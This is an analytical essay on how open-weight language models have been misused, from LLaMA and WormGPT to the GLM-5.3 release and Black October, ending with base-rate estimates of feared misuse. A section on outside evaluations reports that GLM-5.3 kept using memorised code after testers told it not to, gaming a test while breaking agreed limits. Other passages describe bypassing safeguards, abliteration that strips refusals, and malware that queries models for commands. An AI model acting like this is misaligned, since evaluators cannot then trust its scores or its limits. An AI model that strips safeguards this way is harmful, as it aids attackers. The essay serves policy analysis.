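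On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of LLaMA (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They feared that people would use the model for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They thought it "easy to imagine LLaMA being adopted by spammers", as MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* reports.

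The senators' main evidence was that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. This showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but it would give fraudsters little extra help, because most of them can write such a note themselves.

Some AI experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Zuckerberg told his staff that Meta remained committed to open science, and in July the company released Llama 2. Almost anyone could download its weights with permission.

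### What people did with open language models

That same month, the email-security company SlashNext described WormGPT, the first well-known criminal chatbot. Its seller offered it by subscription on criminal forums as a tool for writing scam emails. He said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2021, so it did not depend on the LLaMA leak. He closed it in August, after Krebs published his name.

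Imitators such as FraudGPT followed. Trend Micro investigated several and found no conclusive proof that they worked. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots that used the WormGPT name. One appeared to run on xAI's closed model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model, so criminal chatbots do not necessarily run on open models. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims of any of these chatbots.

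Hackers may also have used Meta's models directly. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, mentions a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login credentials.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is much better documented. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future thinks that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites that the network set up that year. It concludes that the articles were probably written on Dougan's own servers by two versions of Llama 3 that other people had modified so that they no longer refused requests, and then published. The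 US Treasury, which imposed sanctions on one of the network's sponsors at the end of 2024, said that a server of this kind let the network avoid foreign hosting services that would block it.

Most of the AI-written articles are reworded genuine news stories, which make the sites look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had not yet published any of CopyCop's own stories. Those stories rely on forged documents, deepfakes and staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, and sympathetic influencers spread them. Recorded Future calls the network's impact significant, but a year earlier it had found that the AI-written articles got little or no amplification on social media and that people had probably written the targeted ones (Recorded Future 2024). The language models seem to have supplied filler, while most of the influence came from the fabricated stories and the people who spread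 them.

Running its own models also somewhat lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. Some still contained the model's remarks about the rewriting task, and Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. In January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for promoting Russian news. He also wanted his articles to reach other AI models, so that chatbots would repeat Russian claims.

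In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware, which it named LAMEHUG, in emails to government bodies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team linked it, with medium confidence, to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. Most malware contains ready-made commands, but LAMEHUG contained descriptions of tasks in ordinary words and used a language model to turn them into commands. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists it as the first known malware to query language models as part of an attack.

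It is hard to see what AI added to the attack, since the tasks included surveying a computer and stealing its files, which malware had done for decades without AI. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) describes the attack as an apparent proof of concept, and nobody seems to have published a count of victims. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which anyone can download, but Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the malware reached it through Hugging Face's online service. Hugging Face could have blocked those requests, but no company could block requests to Dougan's server.

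### NTIA's position in 2024 and official views since

President Biden ordered the NTIA report in October 2023, and the agency published it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. The agency concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, set thresholds for action, and prepare to restrict access if the risks crossed one.

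NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technologies or smaller models, and from models already released. It judged that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on weapons of mass destruction beyond the information on the Internet.

NTIA also saw a weakness in its own advice. Researchers mostly test models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. The agency therefore suggested using the abilities of the best closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years.

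Its report covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, which would have excluded GPT-2, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter models that CopyCop probably used. Small models are enough to write filler articles, so a monitoring system limited to large ones would have missed the clearest case of state misuse.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July told agencies to encourage open-weight models. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary framework in which developers give the government early access to advanced models for cybersecurity tests. Officials first planned to exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). About a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED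 report that the White House would include open-weight models in the framework once they reached frontier-level capability.

The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes procurement bans and support for American competitors, but no outright ban on the Chinese models.

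Software companies want to keep access to open-weight models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had cited lower costs across many industries in its appeal to lawmakers. US policy is still close to NTIA's advice, except that officials now seem to think capable open models should be tested before release.

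### Why counts of misuse cannot be compared

Several developers of closed models publish reports of misuse they find on their own services. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude in a theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in the summer of 2025. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-backed group used Claude against about 30 targets and broke into a few of them.

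According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October 2026 that others had sent Claude huge numbers of requests to extract its reasoning and abilities, a practice called distillation. Anthropic could see the pattern because every request passed through its service.

Meta has no comparable way to see how people use Llama. Recorded Future had to infer which model CopyCop used from clues that a more careful operator would not have left. One article included the model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023, and a French television interview with Dougan showed a script that called a program for running models locally. The closest match the researchers found had a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, so the identification is only probable.

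Closed developers also can't monitor users who switch to a downloaded model. OpenAI saw suspected attackers ask for help running DeepSeek locally, but it couldn't see what they did with the model afterwards.

Published counts of misuse can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 groups misuse closed models and 300 misuse open ones. If developers of closed models detect and report 40 percent of their cases, and outsiders discover 2 percent of the cases with open models, the public record will contain 40 closed cases and 6 open ones. Closed models would appear to have nearly seven times as much misuse as open ones, when they actually had a third as much.

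Reports can also understate misuse of closed models, because a developer may monitor its customers poorly and each company chooses which cases to publish. Bans push some misusers towards downloaded models, so better monitoring of closed services may increase unseen misuse. Open models on hosted services fall in between, because the host could monitor requests but often doesn't publish what it finds.

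Evidence from victims avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on any provider's cooperation. Investigators can count break-ins, stolen records and lost money whichever model the attackers used. They seldom learn which model that was, so these counts can show whether harm is rising but not how much of it open models caused.

### Were the fears wrong, or the models too weak?

There are two main explanations for why little misuse was visible in the years after GPT-2. The forecasters may have misunderstood what limits spam and propaganda, or they may have been right about the threat but too early. We would expect little visible misuse of weak models in either case, so we can't tell from those years which explanation is right. What happened as models improved is better evidence.

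Forecasters seem to have been largely wrong that producing text was the bottleneck for propaganda. Llama 3 writes far better than GPT-2, yet CopyCop's AI-written articles reached few readers. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that spreading a message is harder than producing it. However, CopyCop is only one network, and a propagandist who used AI to hold thousands of convincing personal conversations might have more success than one who filled websites with articles.

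For hacking, the explanation that the models were too weak fits better. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent. APT28's July 2025 malware looked like an experiment. By the autumn of 2026, intruders were using ARTEX, mostly with open-weight models, against hundreds of organisations. Better agent software also contributed to that change, but it would have been of little use with a model that became incoherent after a few paragraphs.

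Fraud is the hardest misuse to judge. By 2023, open models could write the few fluent paragraphs a scam email needs, so their limitations can't explain why so few cases have been documented since. Criminals may have found closed chatbots good enough, or used open models without anyone noticing, and the small number of cases is consistent with both.

The years with little known misuse are therefore weak evidence about how a much stronger model might be misused. They are better evidence about tasks that weak models could do, such as writing filler text, than about tasks those models could not do.

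### The record for GPT-2 and LLaMA

1. What people feared: OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing from GPT-2. The senators feared spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment from LLaMA.
2. Whether it happened, and when: OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 in nine months. A criminal chatbot built on GPT-J appeared in 2023, two years after that model's release. Russian groups were using open models for propaganda and experimental malware by 2025. Nobody has shown that the leaked LLaMA weights caused the wave of crime that the senators feared.
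3. Scale: more than 300 CopyCop sites in 2025, most of them with few readers as far as anyone can tell, and one known malware campaign. Misuse on private computers is uncounted.
4. What the release added: GPT-2 probably added very little, since outsiders could replicate it. Later open models gave CopyCop cheap text that no provider could cut off, at some cost in quality.
5. Misuse that the forecasters missed: malware that asks a model for its commands while it runs, and propaganda written partly for other AI models to absorb.

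## GLM-5.3: a test of the forecasts in progress

GPT-2 and LLaMA were too weak to show what criminals would do with a stronger open model. GLM-5.3 can find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them, and the Beijing company Z.ai published its weights at the end of August 2026. Several people had forecast in April what would happen once criminals could get such a model. About 14 weeks of events now provide useful evidence about those forecasts, but not enough to settle whether they were right.

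### The forecast of April 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It reports that Glasswing's members used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

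Attackers have historically exploited only about 6 percent of vulnerabilities, and building an exploit takes skilled people a long time. Mythos Preview could build one alone, perhaps within hours of finding the flaw, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. AI can therefore raise the number of exploited flaws both by finding more of them and by making a larger share exploitable. Suppose researchers disclose 50,000 flaws a year and attackers exploit 6 percent, or 3,000. If AI doubles the number of flaws found, attackers exploit 6,000 at the same rate. If it also doubles the share they can exploit, they exploit 12,000.

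Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, later collected some of the April forecasts to argue with them in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe" once such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Mythos would give attackers exploits for nearly all software, and predicted "chaos". None of these statements included a date or an amount of damage. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) made a forecast that was easier to check, that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months.

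Lambert had disagreed at the time. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that the alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed, though he accepted that the danger to computer security was more tangible. He was reassured that open models usually took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones could do, and that a model of Mythos's size would be expensive to run. He guessed that it had 8 trillion parameters and would need about 100 high-end processors, costing some $10,000 a day, but stressed that these figures were rough.

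### How Z.ai released the model

Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company thought the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, and admitted that it could not control what people did with them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that, three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,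 publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills.

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, a far weaker model, in full. Two weeks is enough to test safeguards, but much less than organisations usually need to install a patch. Defenders got most of their head start from Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. At one byte per parameter, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, its weights take up 320 gigabytes. A server with eight of the processors Lambert had in mind has twice that memory and would cost about $800 a day at his prices. A gang like Conti, which was willing to pay for a Cobalt Strike licence, could easily afford that.

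Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some improvement, since Axios reports that it had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial learning from text. This matters more for forecasting, because anyone with the weights and enough money can continue that training. A test at release therefore measures only what the model can do at that point.

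### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July, before GLM-5.3 existed. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to problems for someone with ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

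The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. Together these results gave the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

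The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably means its results slightly overstate the gap. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long task.

Lower prices narrow the practical gap further. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts don't help if the model always stalls at the same step. Security researchers were already worried about price in June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost about half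 as much to run as its closed rivals.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The best evidence on this comes from ExploitBench, a test based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the percentage of success markers it reaches, which range from crashing the program to running code of its choice. CAISI ran the test in July. In August, a wire report by Baptista and Chen gave Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model restricted to vetted organisations.

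| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

CAISI rebuilt the test with its own software, so its scores and Z.ai's aren't strictly comparable. If they are roughly comparable, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, sooner than the shortest delay Lambert had described.

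GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest closed models at turning flaws into attacks. In a timed test, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so the gap widened from 76 tasks to 117. The two models were about equal at finding and confirming flaws. On CyberGym, which tests that skill, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for its own model and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. The size of the gap depends on the task, so a forecast that puts open models a single number of months behind closed ones will be wrong for some tasks.

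### What outside evaluators found

Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute tested how well it could develop attack code. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as capable at this as its predecessor, which agrees with Z.ai's own account.

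Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which is a fair standard for an attacker, who can often try again. It moved between machines, repaired its own scripts when they failed and extracted the target data. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that no openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed ones. Irregular had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

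Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This would not help an attacker find a flaw nobody has noticed, since that flaw would already be in the original code. Scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate the danger. The three completed attacks came from a separate test.

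Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach the right answer. This is also a problem for honest users, since a security tester needs an agent that stays within the agreed limits.

The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws and combine them into an attack. The result was a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, without the user clicking on anything. Lambert correctly points out that finding an exploit is one step among several, and that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. But criminals have long known how to lure people to web pages.

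### Safeguards that users can remove

Anthropic's assessment of 29 September focused on the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique. A technique that works 64 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three independent tries about 95 percent of the time. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

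Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments see Chinese open-weight models as unsafe. But evaluators without that interest had similar findings on this point. Irregular met no refusals, and AISI could get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten requests to build exploits that gave no purpose. The safeguards depended more on whether the user stated a malicious purpose than on whether the work was dangerous, and criminals don't have to state their purpose.

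Anthropic's comparison with its own models also omits that closed models have malicious users. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes malicious use of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted the activity in each case and found none on Fable or Mythos.

The bypass rate matters less for people who run an open model themselves, because they can remove its refusals. One method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and cancels it. Misusers don't need the skill to do this themselves, since others publish altered models like the ones CopyCop used. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Attackers can also make up for any quality lost in the alteration by training the model further on hacking. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive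 AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects this training to make open models more useful to attackers than closed ones.

### Black October

In early October, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought this would be "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He added that his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple important computer systems, and that they were "set up to be wrong".

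A run of critical disclosures followed that became known as Black October. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let an attacker run code on servers using PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, recounts that security teams at Calif and Wiz found the flaws with the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it, which the AI models later did.

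The developers meant to publish the patch on 22 October, but on 20 October somebody posted on the discussion site Hacker News that the flaws existed. *PHP2Shell* (2026), an article in the unrelated security publication The Hacker News, reported on 21 October that PHP would release the patch that afternoon and that nobody had yet seen an attack. Silcock writes that attackers were already using the flaws by the time the patch came out. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a leaked video of the exploit, and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early.

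Thousands of websites were affected, including those of the Wikimedia Foundation and parts of the British government, as well as Japanese banking systems. Many operators took their servers offline. Others had no patch to install because they ran old versions of PHP that its developers no longer support. The security company Mallory counted about 884,000 Internet-facing machines that reported an unsupported version, 59 percent of all those that reported a PHP version.

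Silcock also reports that some sceptics think the danger was overblown, since AI models are prone to produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions. Silcock himself concludes that agents now work back from a patch to an exploit so quickly that users should assume one is circulating as soon as the patch appears. Before 2026, the median public exploit took two days.

### What remains of Lambert's forecast

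On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by what he had written, but said he was nervous about it. He admitted that he was not a security expert and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. The line he now drew was between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. His revised position amounts to three predictions:

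1. Security incidents will increase, but as an acceleration of what was already happening.
2. Open-weight models will not cause harm on a scale unknown before AI.
3. Public infrastructure will keep working.

The first is hard to grade because nobody publishes a consistent monthly count of break-ins. Lambert himself noted an uptick in reported hacks and a steep rise in disclosed vulnerabilities. The second has held so far, judging by the public evidence. The third has mostly held, although some public services went offline in October. In that case, closed models had found the flaw, and the services were interrupted largely because people were protecting their own systems.

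Timing is a more serious problem with using GLM-5.3 to grade the original claim. Lambert wrote about Mythos weights becoming public in April, but GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, after defenders had spent almost five months with Mythos Preview. We would expect a quiet autumn if such models are not very dangerous, but also if they are dangerous and the restriction gave defenders enough time. To tell these apart, we would need to know how many of Glasswing's 10,000 flaws attackers would have found first, and how many have been patched. Even if GLM-5.3 caused no known harm, that would not show that Anthropic was wrong to wait.

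Several critics think the harm has already begun. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, compare the public mood in late November to that of early 2020, before most people took Covid seriously. They list incidents from a few weeks, including the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's loss of $6.34 billion and break-ins at 1Password and PingCAP. But the list also includes an aviation stoppage caused by a router upgrade, and it doesn't separate incidents that involved AI from those that didn't. Lambert gives the Binance theft little weight because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before they had AI.

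Joshua Saxe makes a different case against complacency in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that no single task holds back most criminals, so a model that helps with many tasks and runs on private hardware could change cybercrime as a whole, even if it is no better than an expert at any of them. Anthropic likewise concludes in its threat report that faster and broader work at every stage of an attack is a greater risk than exploits alone. On this view, ExploitBench scores measure the wrong thing, and GLM-5.2's gap with Mythos Preview matters less than its use without a provider monitoring it.

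Saxe nevertheless opposes restrictions. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled teams could already break into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain. He adds that AI tools for deceiving people have existed for a few years without transforming crime. This last argument is weaker, since a model's ability to write a convincing email is little evidence of its ability to break into a network.

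Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models and do "some number of billions of dollars in damage". It argues that governments need not act in advance because, unlike with an AI takeover, they will see the harm happening and can respond. The argument depends on the damage arriving gradually. WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their damage within days, though governments and companies recovered. A Lawfare column is more pessimistic but recommends a similar policy. It argues that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos on a desktop computer and that governments should spend their effort on better security.

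### Which attacks involved an open model?

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things as evidence. Researchers disclosing a flaw, criminals using AI, and criminals using GLM-5.3 are separate events. There is much less evidence for the second than for the first, and much less again for the third.

| Type of event | What the record contains | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find and disclose flaws | PHP2Shell, more than 10,000 flaws from Glasswing, and more than 2,400 that Z.ai credits to its models | Mostly closed, and GLM |
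| Attackers demonstrably use AI | Anthropic's cases up to August, and the ARTEX campaigns | Closed and open |
| Attackers use an open-weight model | Many ARTEX attacks | Mainly DeepSeek's, mostly through hosted services |
| Attackers use GLM-5.3 | No clear case in the main accounts of the ARTEX campaigns | – |
| Break-ins with no public account of AI's role | Binance, 1Password, PingCAP | Unknown |

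One early case is easy to misclassify. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent framework can be open-source while the model it calls is closed, so that description doesn't show whether the attackers used an open-weight model. The attack also came before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

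Of the main accounts of ARTEX, only Joensen's names GLM-5.3, and he ran it against his own company's domain. The operator who switched to Chinese models after Claude refused could also have used GLM-5.3. Investigators are unlikely to identify a model that an intruder runs privately, so the lack of a clear case after 14 weeks is some evidence that GLM-5.3 has not set off a wave of attacks, and much weaker evidence that criminals aren't using it. NotPetya came 74 days after the EternalBlue leak, so 14 weeks is long enough for a disaster of that kind, but Cobalt Strike took years to become common among criminals.

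### Open models in defence

Hugging Face is the clearest case of a defender who needed an open model. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, its staff asked leading American models to help investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Investigating an attack means reading malicious code and reconstructing what the intruder did, so requests for help with it closely resemble requests for help preparing an attack.

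Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders too. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Similarly, Lambert's main argument for open models is that they balance attack with defence.

How much this helps depends on whether people fix the flaws the models find. Many administrators in Farmer's survey had left flaws unfixed, and PHP's developers knew about one of their two flaws for two years. Attackers and defenders can now both find flaws easily, but defenders still have to write a patch and persuade everyone to install it, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

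### The provisional record for GLM-5.3

1. What people feared: in April, forecasters expected a disaster, chaos or severe fallout if an ability like that of Mythos Preview reached criminals and hostile states. Lambert expected an acceleration of existing trouble.
2. Whether it happened, and when: the ability spread in under five months, going by ExploitBench. The feared disaster had not followed about 14 weeks after Z.ai published the weights, and the main accounts of the autumn's AI-run attacks contain no clear case involving GLM-5.3.
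3. Scale: unknown for GLM-5.3 itself. Disclosures of vulnerabilities rose steeply in the autumn, and a single theft cost Binance $6.34 billion, but neither has a demonstrated link to the model.
4. What the release added: exploit-writing close to that of Mythos Preview for anyone with a suitable server, without monitoring and with safeguards that users can remove. Defenders gained the same tool, after a head start with closed models.
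5. Misuse that the forecasters missed: none yet that involves GLM-5.3. The April forecasts did not mention the way PHP2Shell caused trouble, when honest researchers found a flaw with closed models and the news leaked before the patch was ready.

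## How often the feared misuse happened

GLM-5.3 has been public for only about 14 weeks, but most of the earlier releases have been out for more than three years, and PGP for 35. Those periods are long enough to compare the feared misuse with what happened. The lag in the table is the time from release to the first documented misuse.

| Release | Fear | Outcome | Lag | Scale | What the release added | Misuse that forecasters missed |
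|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1991 | Criminals out of reach, police devastated | Criminals hid messages, but no devastation | About 3 years | 486 unreadable US wiretaps in 2025 | Little on its own | Ransomware by strangers |
| SATAN, 1995 | Break-ins by the unskilled | Not seen | None documented | Reported incidents rose 3% that year | Probably little | None recorded |
| Published exploits, including Metasploit | Attacks before users could patch | Yes | Often under a month | Attempts on 22% of flaws with public code | Earlier, wider attacks | None stands out |
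| Cobalt Strike, 2012 | No public forecast on record | – | 4 years | In 28% of Mandiant's 2021 investigations | Quiet movement through networks | Ransomware on whole networks |
| Hidden Tear, 2015 | Extortion by novices | Yes | Under 3 months | About 100 strains, few victims | Ransomware for people who could not buy or write it | A gang blackmailed its author |
| Mirai, 2016 | A flood of new botnets | Yes | 3 weeks | 33 botnets, 15,194 attacks | More operators, longer life | Amazon and Twitter went down |
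| EternalBlue, 2017 | Attacks on unpatched Windows | Yes | 18 days at most | Perhaps $14 billion | WannaCry's global spread | Fake ransomware that destroyed files |
| Deepfake tools, from 2017 | A fake swings an election; ordinary women become targets | No confirmed case; yes | None | 14.9 million downloads of "Celebrity" variants | Much for sexual images, little for politics | Candidates signed their own fakes |
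| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, spam and phishing in bulk | Not seen | None documented | None known | Very little | None recorded |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Spam, fraud and malware | Not shown | None documented for the leaked weights | Unknown | Unclear | Later open models wrote commands for malware |
| ARTEX, 2026 | Main warnings came after the attacks | – | About a month | Over 200 targets in one campaign | Speed and volume | Stolen AI access paid for more theft |
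| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Disaster if criminals got such a model | Not in 14 weeks | No clear case | Unknown | Strong exploit-writing without monitoring | None yet |

### Three base rates

Eight of the twelve entries can be used to calculate how often the feared misuse happened. ARTEX and GLM-5.3 are too recent to judge, and Cobalt Strike has no forecast to check. The entry for published exploits covers thousands of separate releases, so it works better as a comparison group.

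The calculation covers three outcomes: whether anyone documented malicious use within three years, whether the specific harm people feared has happened, and whether it happened on the scale they feared.

| Release | Misuse within 3 years | Feared harm | Feared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Yes | Yes | No |
| SATAN | No | No | No |
| Hidden Tear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mirai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EternalBlue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
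| Deepfake tools | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-2 | No | No | No |
| LLaMA | No | No | No |
| Total | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Some of these answers are judgement calls. For deepfake tools, the feared harm is the one that dominated public debate, an undetected fake that swings an election. PGP is marked "yes" for harm because criminals did use encryption to protect messages from wiretaps, though mostly decades later and with other software. The LLaMA entries cover only the leaked weights, not the successor model Llama 3, which Russian propagandists later used.

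The obvious estimate of a base rate is *k* / *n*, where *k* of *n* cases had the outcome. With few cases it can be absurd. If none of the eight releases had led to misuse, it would give a rate of zero, as if misuse were impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction in the eighteenth century, (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). It amounts to adding two imaginary cases, one with the outcome and one without. The rule is exactly right for someone who thought every possible rate equally likely before seeing any cases. It gives:

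- misuse within three years: (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 60 percent;
- the feared harm: (4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 50 percent;
- harm on the feared scale: (2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 30 percent.

These figures are very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, the true rate behind the 30 percent estimate has a 95 percent chance of being between 7 and 60 percent.

Laplace's rule is a bad way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. None of the eight releases killed a million people, so the rule gives a (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10 percent chance that the next one will. That estimate is above zero only because the rule adds one imaginary catastrophe to the count. Eight releases without a catastrophe are good evidence against a rate of 50 percent, but they don't help us tell a rate of 1 percent from one in a million.

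### How far the rates move

The rate is 60 percent if any misuse counts, but 30 percent if only harm on the feared scale counts. It also depends on the time limit and how cases are grouped.

| Outcome | Change | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Limit of one year | 4 of 8 | 50% |
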